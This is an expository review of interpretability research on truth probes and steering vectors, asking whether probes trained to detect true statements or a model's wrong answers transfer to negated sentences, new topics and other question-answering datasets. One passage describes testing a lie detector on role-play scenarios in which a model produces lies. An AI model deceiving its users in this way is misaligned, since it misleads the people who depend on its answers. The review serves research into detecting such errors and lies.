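# Do truth probes and steering vectors for factual recall work outside the data they were trained on?

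## What are belief probes and steering vectors, and what does it mean for them to transfer?

A language model can answer many factual questions without being given a document. For example, it completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", using knowledge stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this factual recall. Models also give wrong answers, which read as fluently as right ones, so several research groups have looked for signs of truth or error in the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

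A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input and predicts a label such as true or false. A belief probe is meant to detect what the model represents as true, which may not match the facts. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to the internal numbers to change the model's output as it runs. The same vector can be used for both purposes, though the one that best distinguishes true from false is often a poor choice for changing answers.

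A probe or steering vector transfers if it still works on data unlike the data used to build it. Suppose the true sentences in a training set happen to be shorter than the false ones. A probe could then score well by detecting length, even on held-out sentences from the same set, because they share that pattern. Only a different dataset would expose the problem. Most experiments on this question use models with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters and open weights, which let anyone inspect their internals. The results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

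### Hidden states, layers and token positions

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, d is 4,096 and there are 32 layers. Each layer adds two terms to the vector at each position:

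h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state, or activation, of token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term m comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

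In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can hold information from the whole text. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) records activations there for this reason, and most probing studies also record them there.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to choose which hidden states to probe. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples and then the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far this moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". The hidden states that mattered were those over the city name, the end of the sentence including its full stop, and the last token of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark thought the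 states at the end of the sentence probably stored its truth value, and trained their probes on them.

Researchers also have to choose a layer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained separate classifiers at five depths. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed one layer in advance, at about 44% of the model's depth. A "truth direction" is therefore defined at a particular layer and token position of a particular model.

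### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account has three steps and comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied prompts that name a subject and a relation and leave the model to supply the answer, as in the Beats Music example.

1. In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of the subject fills up with facts about the subject. The MLPs do most of this work. When Geva and colleagues switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words that they could decode from that hidden state fell by about 88%. Switching off attention cost less than 30%.
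2. In the middle layers, attention carries information to the last token of the prompt, first from the relation and then from the subject. Blocking the path from the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the one attribute that the relation asks for. Attention heads often perform this step too, in the same operation that moves the subject's information across. In GPT-2 the top word in an attention update matched the final answer for 68% of the prompts.

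This evidence is limited because Geva and colleagues tested only two GPT models, of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and only on prompts that the models completed correctly. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. They confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. One of their three tests did not show the Qwen effect, and they attributed this to a weakness in that test. Researchers still commonly use the broad sequence as a reference point. For example, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) base their analysis of wrong answers on it in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*.

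None of the three steps checks whether the answer is correct. They describe how "Apple" reaches the output, but not whether any hidden state also marks that answer as true.

### Three linear probes

Let h be a hidden state and y its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe is a direction w in the same space. Its score is the dot product w·h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher score counts as "more true". The common linear probes differ in how they compute w.

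Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and searches for the w and b under which the training labels are most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The mean difference needs no search. With μ₁ as the average hidden state of the true examples and μ₀ as that of the false ones,

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

The linear discriminant corrects the mean difference for how widely the examples of each class spread:

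w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Take a space of two dimensions in which the class averages differ by 2 along each. If the variance within each class is 4 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, and the two vary independently, the mean difference is (2, 2) and the discriminant is (0.5, 2). The discriminant gives the noisy dimension a quarter of the weight of the clean one.

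Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data, logistic regression and the linear discriminant find the same direction if both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. The difference between the class means generally points in a different direction. Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only when the test sentences come from the training dataset, and use the plain mean difference for every other dataset. They do this because the covariance Σ describes how one dataset varies, and sentences about cities vary in different ways than sentences about numbers.

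When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker use Σ + λI instead, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A very large λ gives back the mean difference, and the correction grows as λ shrinks.

Some probes are not linear. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers, which can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

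### Steering vectors

Additive steering changes the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h' = h + a·v,

where v is the steering vector and a sets the strength of the push. A negative a pushes the other way.

The best-known recipe for v is contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions with two options. Each question p yields two prompts that differ only in the final letter: c⁺ is the letter of the wanted behaviour (a factual answer, say) and c⁻ the letter of its opposite. They record the hidden state at that letter and average the differences over the dataset D:

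v = (1/|D|) Σ [h(p, c⁺) − h(p, c⁻)]

Here Σ is an ordinary sum, and v is again the mean difference, computed over matched pairs. They then add v, multiplied by a, at every token position after the user's prompt.

The strength a must be chosen carefully. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the generated text worse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points to another weakness: the method adds the same push however much of the target behaviour the model already shows. The same value of a can also have different effects in different models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model, so they scale the push by the length of h.

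They also compare directions at equal levels of side effect, meaning how much steering changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. They measure this by comparing next-token predictions on neutral sentences with and without steering, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Zero means no change. Without a control like this, a vector can look effective just because it disturbs the model more.

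### AUROC and retained signal

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random true example scores above a random false one. Suppose three true sentences score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The true sentence scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the probe's scores still carry information about truth, but with the sign reversed.

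Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a cut-off between "true" and "false", and a cut-off that works well on one dataset can work badly on another. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, when they reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's work. On sentences written by the model OPT-6.7B, the classifier on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.77 but labelled only 64% of the sentences correctly. Tuning the cut-off on held-out data raised accuracy to 73%.

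Retained signal expresses how much of a probe's performance above chance survives a move:

retained signal = (AUROC after transfer − 0.5) / (reference AUROC − 0.5)

If a probe scores 0.90 on its own dataset and 0.70 on a new one, and chance is 0.50, it retains 0.20/0.40, or 50%, of its above-chance performance. Dividing the raw scores would give 78% and greatly overstate how well the probe transfers.

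The fraction retained depends on which probe is the reference. If a probe trained on the new dataset itself reaches only 0.75 there, then the transferred probe retains 0.20/0.25, or 80%, of what that kind of probe can achieve on that data. The 50% figure also includes the loss that comes from the new dataset being harder, which the 80% figure excludes. Sadeghi and Becker likewise always use the target model's own probe as the reference when they transfer probes from one model to another.

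Steering has no single metric equivalent to AUROC. Panickssery and colleagues measure the probability of the answer letter that matches the wanted behaviour, or have GPT-4 rate how strongly free text shows that behaviour. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measure how much steering changes the margin between the true answer and the highest-scoring false one.

### What the label "true" can mean

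A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, and studies of truth probes use different kinds of labels. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia normally answers "Sydney" but says "Canberra" in one of five random samples.

Statement probes are trained on sentences labeled by whether they are true, regardless of what the model would have said. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is labeled true. Marks and Tegmark use only such sentences, and say that a question followed by an answer, such as "What country is Paris in? France", has no truth value in their sense.

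The model's own answer, "Sydney", is wrong. Answer probes learn from labels that mark the model's answers as right or wrong. These labels differ between models, since another model may get the same question right. They also depend on how the answers are marked. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, sample 32 responses per question and compare each with the reference answer by approximate string matching, which counts a request for clarification as an error.

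Yet the model can produce the right answer, because "Canberra" did appear. Sadeghi and Becker label questions this way, using the model's most likely answer and five random samples, and they read the hidden state before the model starts to answer. Their label misses some knowledge, because an answer with a 15% chance per sample appears in none of the five samples 44% of the time.

A probe that does well on one of these labels may fail on another even if nothing is wrong with the probe. All three labels are based on the facts rather than on belief, so a direction found this way must meet further criteria to count as a belief.

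### The main datasets

Eight datasets recur in this research. Azaria and Mitchell built True-False for their probes. They made most of its sentences by filling templates from tables, and made the false ones by swapping in a value from another row. Marks and Tegmark built the cities dataset, which has one true and one false sentence per city. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other.

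For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, and dropped many that GPT-3 consistently got right. They count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

The other five are question-answering sets, some of which were first built for another purpose. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) supplied about six evidence documents per question to test reading comprehension. Researchers leave such documents out when they test factual recall. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA because the questions in existing sets, such as Natural Questions, are mostly about popular entities. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA as a harder test for frontier models.

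| Dataset | Contents | Usual label in probing |
|---|---|---|
| True-False | 6,084 sentences on six topics | Truth of the sentence |
| cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]", plus a negated version | Truth of the sentence |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions in 38 categories, with true and false reference answers | Truth of a given answer |
| TriviaQA | 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts | Correctness of the model's answer |
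| Natural Questions | Questions in varied wording, often about popular entities | Correctness of the model's answer |
| PopQA | 14,000 questions from Wikidata, in 16 relation types | Correctness, or whether the model can reach the answer |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short, hard questions with a single answer | Correctness of the model's answer |
| HaluEval | Questions with a knowledge passage, which Bhandari and colleagues remove | Correctness of the model's answer |

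*HalluLens* (2025) calls TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated, though models with 2 or 3 billion parameters still make enough mistakes on TriviaQA to train an answer probe. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) criticizes SimpleQA for drawing its questions from a narrow range of source documents.

### Kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution for a probe if they are held-out examples from its training dataset, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it in some systematic way. The main ways are these:

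- Topic. Azaria and Mitchell train on five of their six topics and test on the sixth.
- Negation. The test sentences contain "not". This small change can reverse a misleading cue. In cities, true sentences tend to be the ones that LLaMA-2-70B finds probable (a correlation of 0.85). In the negated version the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model rates "France" the likeliest country.
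- Format. The wording or layout changes: a paraphrase, a typo, a new prompt, or free text in place of the letters A and B.
- Rarity of the entity. PopQA measures it by monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of all PopQA questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.
- Task. A probe trained on sentences that someone else wrote has to judge the model's own answers, or a probe trained on recall has to judge arithmetic.
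- Difficulty. A move from TriviaQA to SimpleQA brings many more wrong answers, and perhaps errors of another sort.

Real pairs of datasets differ in several of these ways at once. TriviaQA and PopQA differ in the rarity of their entities, their wording and their difficulty. Bhandari and colleagues also found that models ask for clarification far more often on PopQA. We can't tell from a drop in AUROC between the two datasets which difference caused it.

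"Out-of-distribution" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Data can differ from the probe's training set, or from the text that the model learned from and would itself write. Servedio and colleagues criticize True-False for being out-of-distribution in the second sense. It contains the sentence "The zebra uses flying for locomotion," which is ordinary for a probe trained on True-False but which the model would hardly ever produce. A popular misconception from TruthfulQA is unlike that probe's training data but common in the text the model learned from. A question about an obscure author may be unlike both.

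Servedio and colleagues tried to make the test sentences more like the model's own output. They used the model to compute the perplexity of every candidate sentence, a measure of how improbable the text is under that model. They then dropped any fact whose true version did not rank among the more plausible candidates, and favoured plausible falsehoods over absurd ones. Distance from the pre-training text is harder to measure, since many developers do not publish their training data. Partly for this reason, *When Not to Trust Language Models*, and later Cheang and colleagues, use Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often an entity appeared in a model's training data.

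## Does a probe trained on true and false sentences recognise truth in other sentences?

A probe trained on true and false sentences often recognises truth in other sentences when only the topic changes. If the sentences contain the word "not", it can mistake true ones for false and vice versa, although this happens less in more capable models. Researchers established this between 2022 and 2025, mostly on open-weight models of 6 to 70 billion parameters.

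### New topics

Azaria and Mitchell tested each classifier on a topic it had not seen, so that it could not succeed by learning what a true sentence about, say, chemical elements looks like. Guessing would have scored about 50%. At the best layer of each model, they got these accuracies:

| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | Llama-2-7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
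| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

Azaria and Mitchell also trained the same kind of classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model. It reached only 54% accuracy, so the wording alone was not enough to tell true sentences from false ones. When they shuffled the labels, the OPT classifier could fit only 62.5% of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it was probably not just memorising. They suspected that the models' training data contained more about cities and companies than about elements and animals, but they did not test this.

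A probe that detects close association instead of truth would still pass on every held-out topic. Most of the sentences come from templates, and nearly all are affirmative. In such sentences, the true value is usually the one most closely associated with the subject, as Paris is with France.

### A direction found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worried about the labels themselves. People write them, so a probe might learn what people would say. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels. It takes pairs of texts of which exactly one is true, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". The probe assigns a probability p⁺ to one text and p⁻ to the other, and training minimises

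(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change the loss, so the experimenters decide after training which output means "true". They pick the more accurate option, so accuracy on the data used to choose it cannot fall below 50%.

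Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. Its accuracy was 84.8% on UnifiedQA, which was trained specifically to answer questions, but 62.1% on GPT-J, the only one of the six built like today's chat models.

A re-examination of the method on those two models supported part of the claim. One CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so the method was finding something that the datasets share. But on some easy datasets, random, untrained directions averaged 75% accuracy, so 50% is the wrong baseline. There were also at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions with similar accuracy, and in UnifiedQA, removing the first one CCS found lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. This doesn't necessarily undermine the claim, since 20 directions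 that sort the texts in the same way may all reflect one feature. In GPT-J, the accuracy of CCS at the last layer sometimes dropped when a remark such as "That's right!" followed the answer, while logistic regression trained with labels stayed accurate.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy the consistency condition that CCS relies on. For example, when a sentence is paired with its negation, only one of the two contains "not". A probe that outputs 1 for that sentence and 0 for the other has a loss of zero, even though its outputs don't depend on which sentence is true.

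### Negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on LLaMA-30B with simple sentences and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe separated affirmative sentences from negated ones instead of true from false, with an average output of 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. This happened even though they had normalised each group, as Burns and colleagues recommend, to hide the grammatical form.

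They also rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on the same model. It again did well on held-out topics, scoring 81% to 83% on scientific facts and 72% to 77% on companies, depending on the layer. Then they negated the test sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37% to 41% on scientific facts and 43% to 56% on companies.

A score of 37% is more informative than 50%, because reversing every verdict would give 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann list features that could be mistaken for truth in the training data, among them "true and contains no negation". A probe that detected this feature would label every negated sentence false and score about 50%. To score well below chance, a probe must detect something whose correlation with truth reverses in negated sentences. Close association between names fits, because "Paris is not in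 France" pairs two closely associated names and is false.

More training data helped only a little. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test sentences, along with negated sentences from the other topic (550 of them when the test was on facts), accuracy rose to 53–60% on negated facts and 57–63% on negated company sentences. They concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

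### Training on sentences and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark got better results by choosing the training data more carefully. They worked with the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and compared five training sets:

- cities;
- cities plus its negated version;
- number comparisons of the form "x is larger than y", with numbers between 51 and 99;
- those comparisons plus matching ones with "smaller";
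- "likely", a set of non-factual text that ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable.

They tested each probe on all their other datasets. These included translations of Spanish words, pairs of sentences joined by "and" or "or", and three larger collections from earlier work whose sentences are sometimes ambiguous or malformed.

The probes were trained on the hidden states over the full stop because of the results of the patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto. The hidden states at the last token of the prompt were not used because they already contained the answer, and decoding them directly gave words like "true". The largest model was less consistent, as its hidden state over the full stop summarised sentences about cities but not sentences about Spanish translations.

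Adding sentences with the opposite meaning to the training set improved average accuracy on the other datasets. For the sentences about cities, most of the gain came from negated Spanish translations, so the probe may have just learned to handle "not". The gain for number comparisons is harder to explain this way, because adding "smaller" sentences also helped on datasets that look nothing like them. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, a probe trained on both "larger" and "smaller" sentences labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three training methods (logistic regression, mean difference and CCS). This is some of the best evidence for a shared truth direction, since the comparisons and translations share no vocabulary or subject matter.

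However, the result depended on the model's size. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion version, true sentences separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" sentences. True and false sentences of both kinds separated along a common direction only in the 70-billion version.

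Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting probable text. Probes trained on the "likely" set did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, such as the negated Spanish translations (−0.89). The probes trained on true and false sentences must therefore have used something besides probability. Marks and Tegmark could not separate truth from common belief, because they chose only uncontroversial sentences.

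### Pushing along the direction

A probe can detect a feature that the model never uses. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled Spanish translations and a third to label as "TRUE" or "FALSE". While the model processed the third sentence, they either added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the sentence or subtracted it. They scaled the direction so that adding it would give the average false sentence the same probe score as the average true one.

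They measured how much adding the direction closed the normal gap between false and true sentences. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose D averages 0.8 for true sentences and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false sentences to 0.5. This closes (0.5 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or 79%, of the gap. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false sentences "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

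In each cell below, the first figure is for making false sentences look true, and the second is for making true sentences look false.

| Training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
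| larger | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| larger and smaller | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| likely | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used true and false training sentences. Its advantage was large in the 13-billion-parameter model and mostly small in the 70-billion-parameter model. However, the probes classified the Spanish translations about equally well.

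Training on both "larger" and "smaller" sentences made probes more accurate on the Spanish translations, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of intervening with the mean difference from 0.71 to 0.26. The mean difference from the "likely" set closed 70% of the gap in one direction, even though that set contains no true or false sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true Spanish translations are also probable text. They intervened only on the Spanish translations, so we can't tell from the table whether the intervention acts on truth or on something correlated with truth in that dataset.

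### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversals with two directions instead of one. They approximate the hidden state of a sentence as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average hidden state of the dataset the sentence comes from. τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

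For example, suppose there are two affirmative and two negated sentences, represented as points in two dimensions, with μ = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A mean-difference probe trained only on the two affirmative sentences has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). A probe trained on all four has the direction (2, 0).

| Sentence | Truth | Position | Score, affirmative training only | Score, training on all four |
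|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe trained on the two affirmative sentences classifies both correctly but gets both negated sentences wrong. We could not have predicted this error from the affirmative data, because t_G and t_P classify every affirmative sentence the same way. Training on all four sentences cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

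The reversal is not inevitable. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative sentences points along t_G + t_P, and a true negated sentence lies at t_G − t_P. Its score is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

When t_P is the longer of the two, the probe labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. When they are equally long, its accuracy on negated sentences is at chance, and when t_P is shorter, it classifies them correctly but with a smaller margin. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases within LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the cities dataset and its negated version. The two directions were perpendicular in the middle layers and aligned in later ones.

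To test this, Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B to estimate t_G and t_P by least squares from five of the six topics, in affirmative and negated form, and then classified sentences on the sixth. The general direction, t_G, was accurate on both forms, while the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, was accurate on affirmative sentences but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. They found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. True and false number comparisons separated only along t_G, which may mean that the model represents them as neither affirmative nor negated.

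In this test, they subtracted each dataset's own average before classifying. Someone with a single new sentence can't do that, so a practical detector also needs a threshold that works across datasets. Their detector, TTPD, handles this by using a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Subtract the overall average from the training activations and find a truth direction by least squares.
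2. Find the direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences by logistic regression.
3. Reduce each hidden state to two numbers, its projections onto these directions.
4. Combine the two numbers with weights and an offset to get a probability that the sentence is true.

TTPD labelled 94% of simple statements correctly, but on new topics in the familiar format it did no better than logistic regression. It did outperform logistic regression on text that differed more from the training data. Bürger and colleagues tested it on 52 role-play scenarios in which LLaMA-3-8B produced a lie after some preliminary context. *Truth is Universal* reports in its summary that TTPD was 95% accurate (±2 points) on these scenarios, compared with 79% (±8) for logistic regression and 73% (±12) for CCS.

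These results don't show that t_G is a basic feature of the model. It could be a mixture of several features that happen to match on all the sentences tried so far, and it would then fail on text where they differ. Someone replying to this objection in the discussion of that summary accepts that nobody can rule it out without testing many more kinds of shift.

### A wider survey

Each of these studies used a handful of datasets. A larger study in 2024 tested about 1,500 linear probes, made by combining eight methods of computing a probe, 18 datasets and ten layers of LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The datasets included simple statements, topic labels for news articles and multiple-choice questions. Each probe's accuracy on a dataset it wasn't trained on was divided by the best accuracy of any probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 upwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of that best accuracy.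 The best probe, computed as a mean difference, averaged 92.8%.

Unlike retained signal, this measure doesn't subtract chance, so it gives higher scores. If the best probe for a dataset is 90% accurate, random guessing, which is 50% accurate, recovers 56% of that accuracy.

The best probe was trained on DBpedia-14, a dataset for sorting Wikipedia entries into categories. The prompt contains the text to classify, so the task isn't factual recall. A direction for "this answer fits" may be easier to learn from such data than from simple facts. The datasets also clustered by the paper they came from. Each paper has its own prompt style, so some of the transfer may have depended on format.

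### Larger models, questions and context

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether failures on negated sentences were due to the probes or the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about one topic and tested them on negated versions of the same sentences. They used eight Llama models and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

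| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the 13-billion chat model upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute to the model the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed to the probing method. In the four-point example, t_P shrinks relative to t_G as models become more capable. Size can't be the whole cause, since the 8-billion Llama 3.1 does as well as the 13-billion Llama 2, and the two generations also differ in their training data. The criterion for success is also lenient, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass despite being almost useless.

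They also ran a control that the earlier studies lacked, in which they gave the model random weights. On sentences about animals, all four probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the normal Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights. The probes therefore relied on something the model had learned in training.

For their other tests, they trained probes on affirmative and negated sentences from all six topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes transferred to sentences joined by "and" and, less well on three topics, to sentences joined by "or". They also transferred to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where each input was a question with a right or wrong answer attached. Including five solved examples in the prompt generally helped, and giving three of them wrong answers made almost no difference. Probes trained on MMLU itself generally had lower AUROCs on held-out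 MMLU questions than the probes trained on simple sentences. This is unusual, because training on the target dataset normally gives the upper limit on performance. It suggests that clean training sentences can matter more than a matching format.

The same probes also did better than chance when the answer depended on a passage in the prompt, as in reading-comprehension questions and news summaries. This is a different notion of truth, since an answer that follows a false passage counts as correct. This generalisation would be a problem for anyone who wants a probe to detect only what the model recalls from its weights. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probe outputs often change with context that should have no bearing on whether a sentence is true.

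The hardest test used the model's own answers. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. They kept the 80.3% that the sentence-trained probe rated more likely true than false, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe, which had not been trained on any questions, rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the correct ones.

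## Does a probe trained on one question-answering dataset detect wrong answers in another?

In open-weight models of about 2 to 70 billion parameters, a probe trained to detect the model's wrong answers on one set of factual questions usually does better than chance on another set, though in some small models it does little better than chance. Probes transfer much less reliably to other kinds of task, such as mathematical word problems. Transfer between sets of factual questions is the case closest to practical use, because someone who wants to flag a model's errors has reference answers for some questions but not for the ones users will ask.

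### Labelling a model's own answers

An answer probe needs the model's own replies, labelled as correct or wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, collected replies from two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They let the models reply in free text, left out refusals, and for most datasets counted a reply as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative.

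In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the last token comes well after the answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore also probed the exact-answer tokens, the ones whose replacement would change whether the reply is correct. When simple matching could not find these tokens, they used a second language model to identify them. On TriviaQA, probing the last exact-answer token instead of the last generated token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama.

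### How to read a transfer matrix

Studies of transfer usually train one probe per dataset, test each probe on every dataset, and print the AUROCs as a grid. Here is an invented example with two datasets:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Trained on B | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The diagonal shows the in-distribution scores. Comparing scores within a column is fairer than comparing them along a row, because both probes are tested on the same questions. On B, the probe from A retains 0.20/0.22, or 91%, of the above-chance performance of B's own probe. On A, the probe from B retains only 0.10/0.35, or 29%. The drop along the first row is mostly due to B being harder, rather than to poor transfer by A's probe.

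A baseline that needs no training, such as the probability the model gave to its own answer, also helps in judging the probe. If that baseline already yields an AUROC of 0.70 on B, a probe trained on A that scores about the same adds little.

### Ten datasets and a baseline from the model's output

Orgad and colleagues made such a grid for ten datasets, which covered a wider range of tasks than earlier work. Some test factual recall: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and a set of questions about who played which film role. The others include mathematics, sentiment analysis, working out who a pronoun refers to, and questions that come with a supporting text.

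Two of their choices made transfer look stronger. They picked the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset, and they reported max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so a probe that scores 0.30 appears as 0.70. This metric is reasonable for testing whether two datasets share an axis, but someone using the probe without labels would not know that its sign had flipped and would trust the wrong answers. Because the metric cannot fall below 0.5, finding that most entries exceeded 0.5 is weak evidence of transfer.

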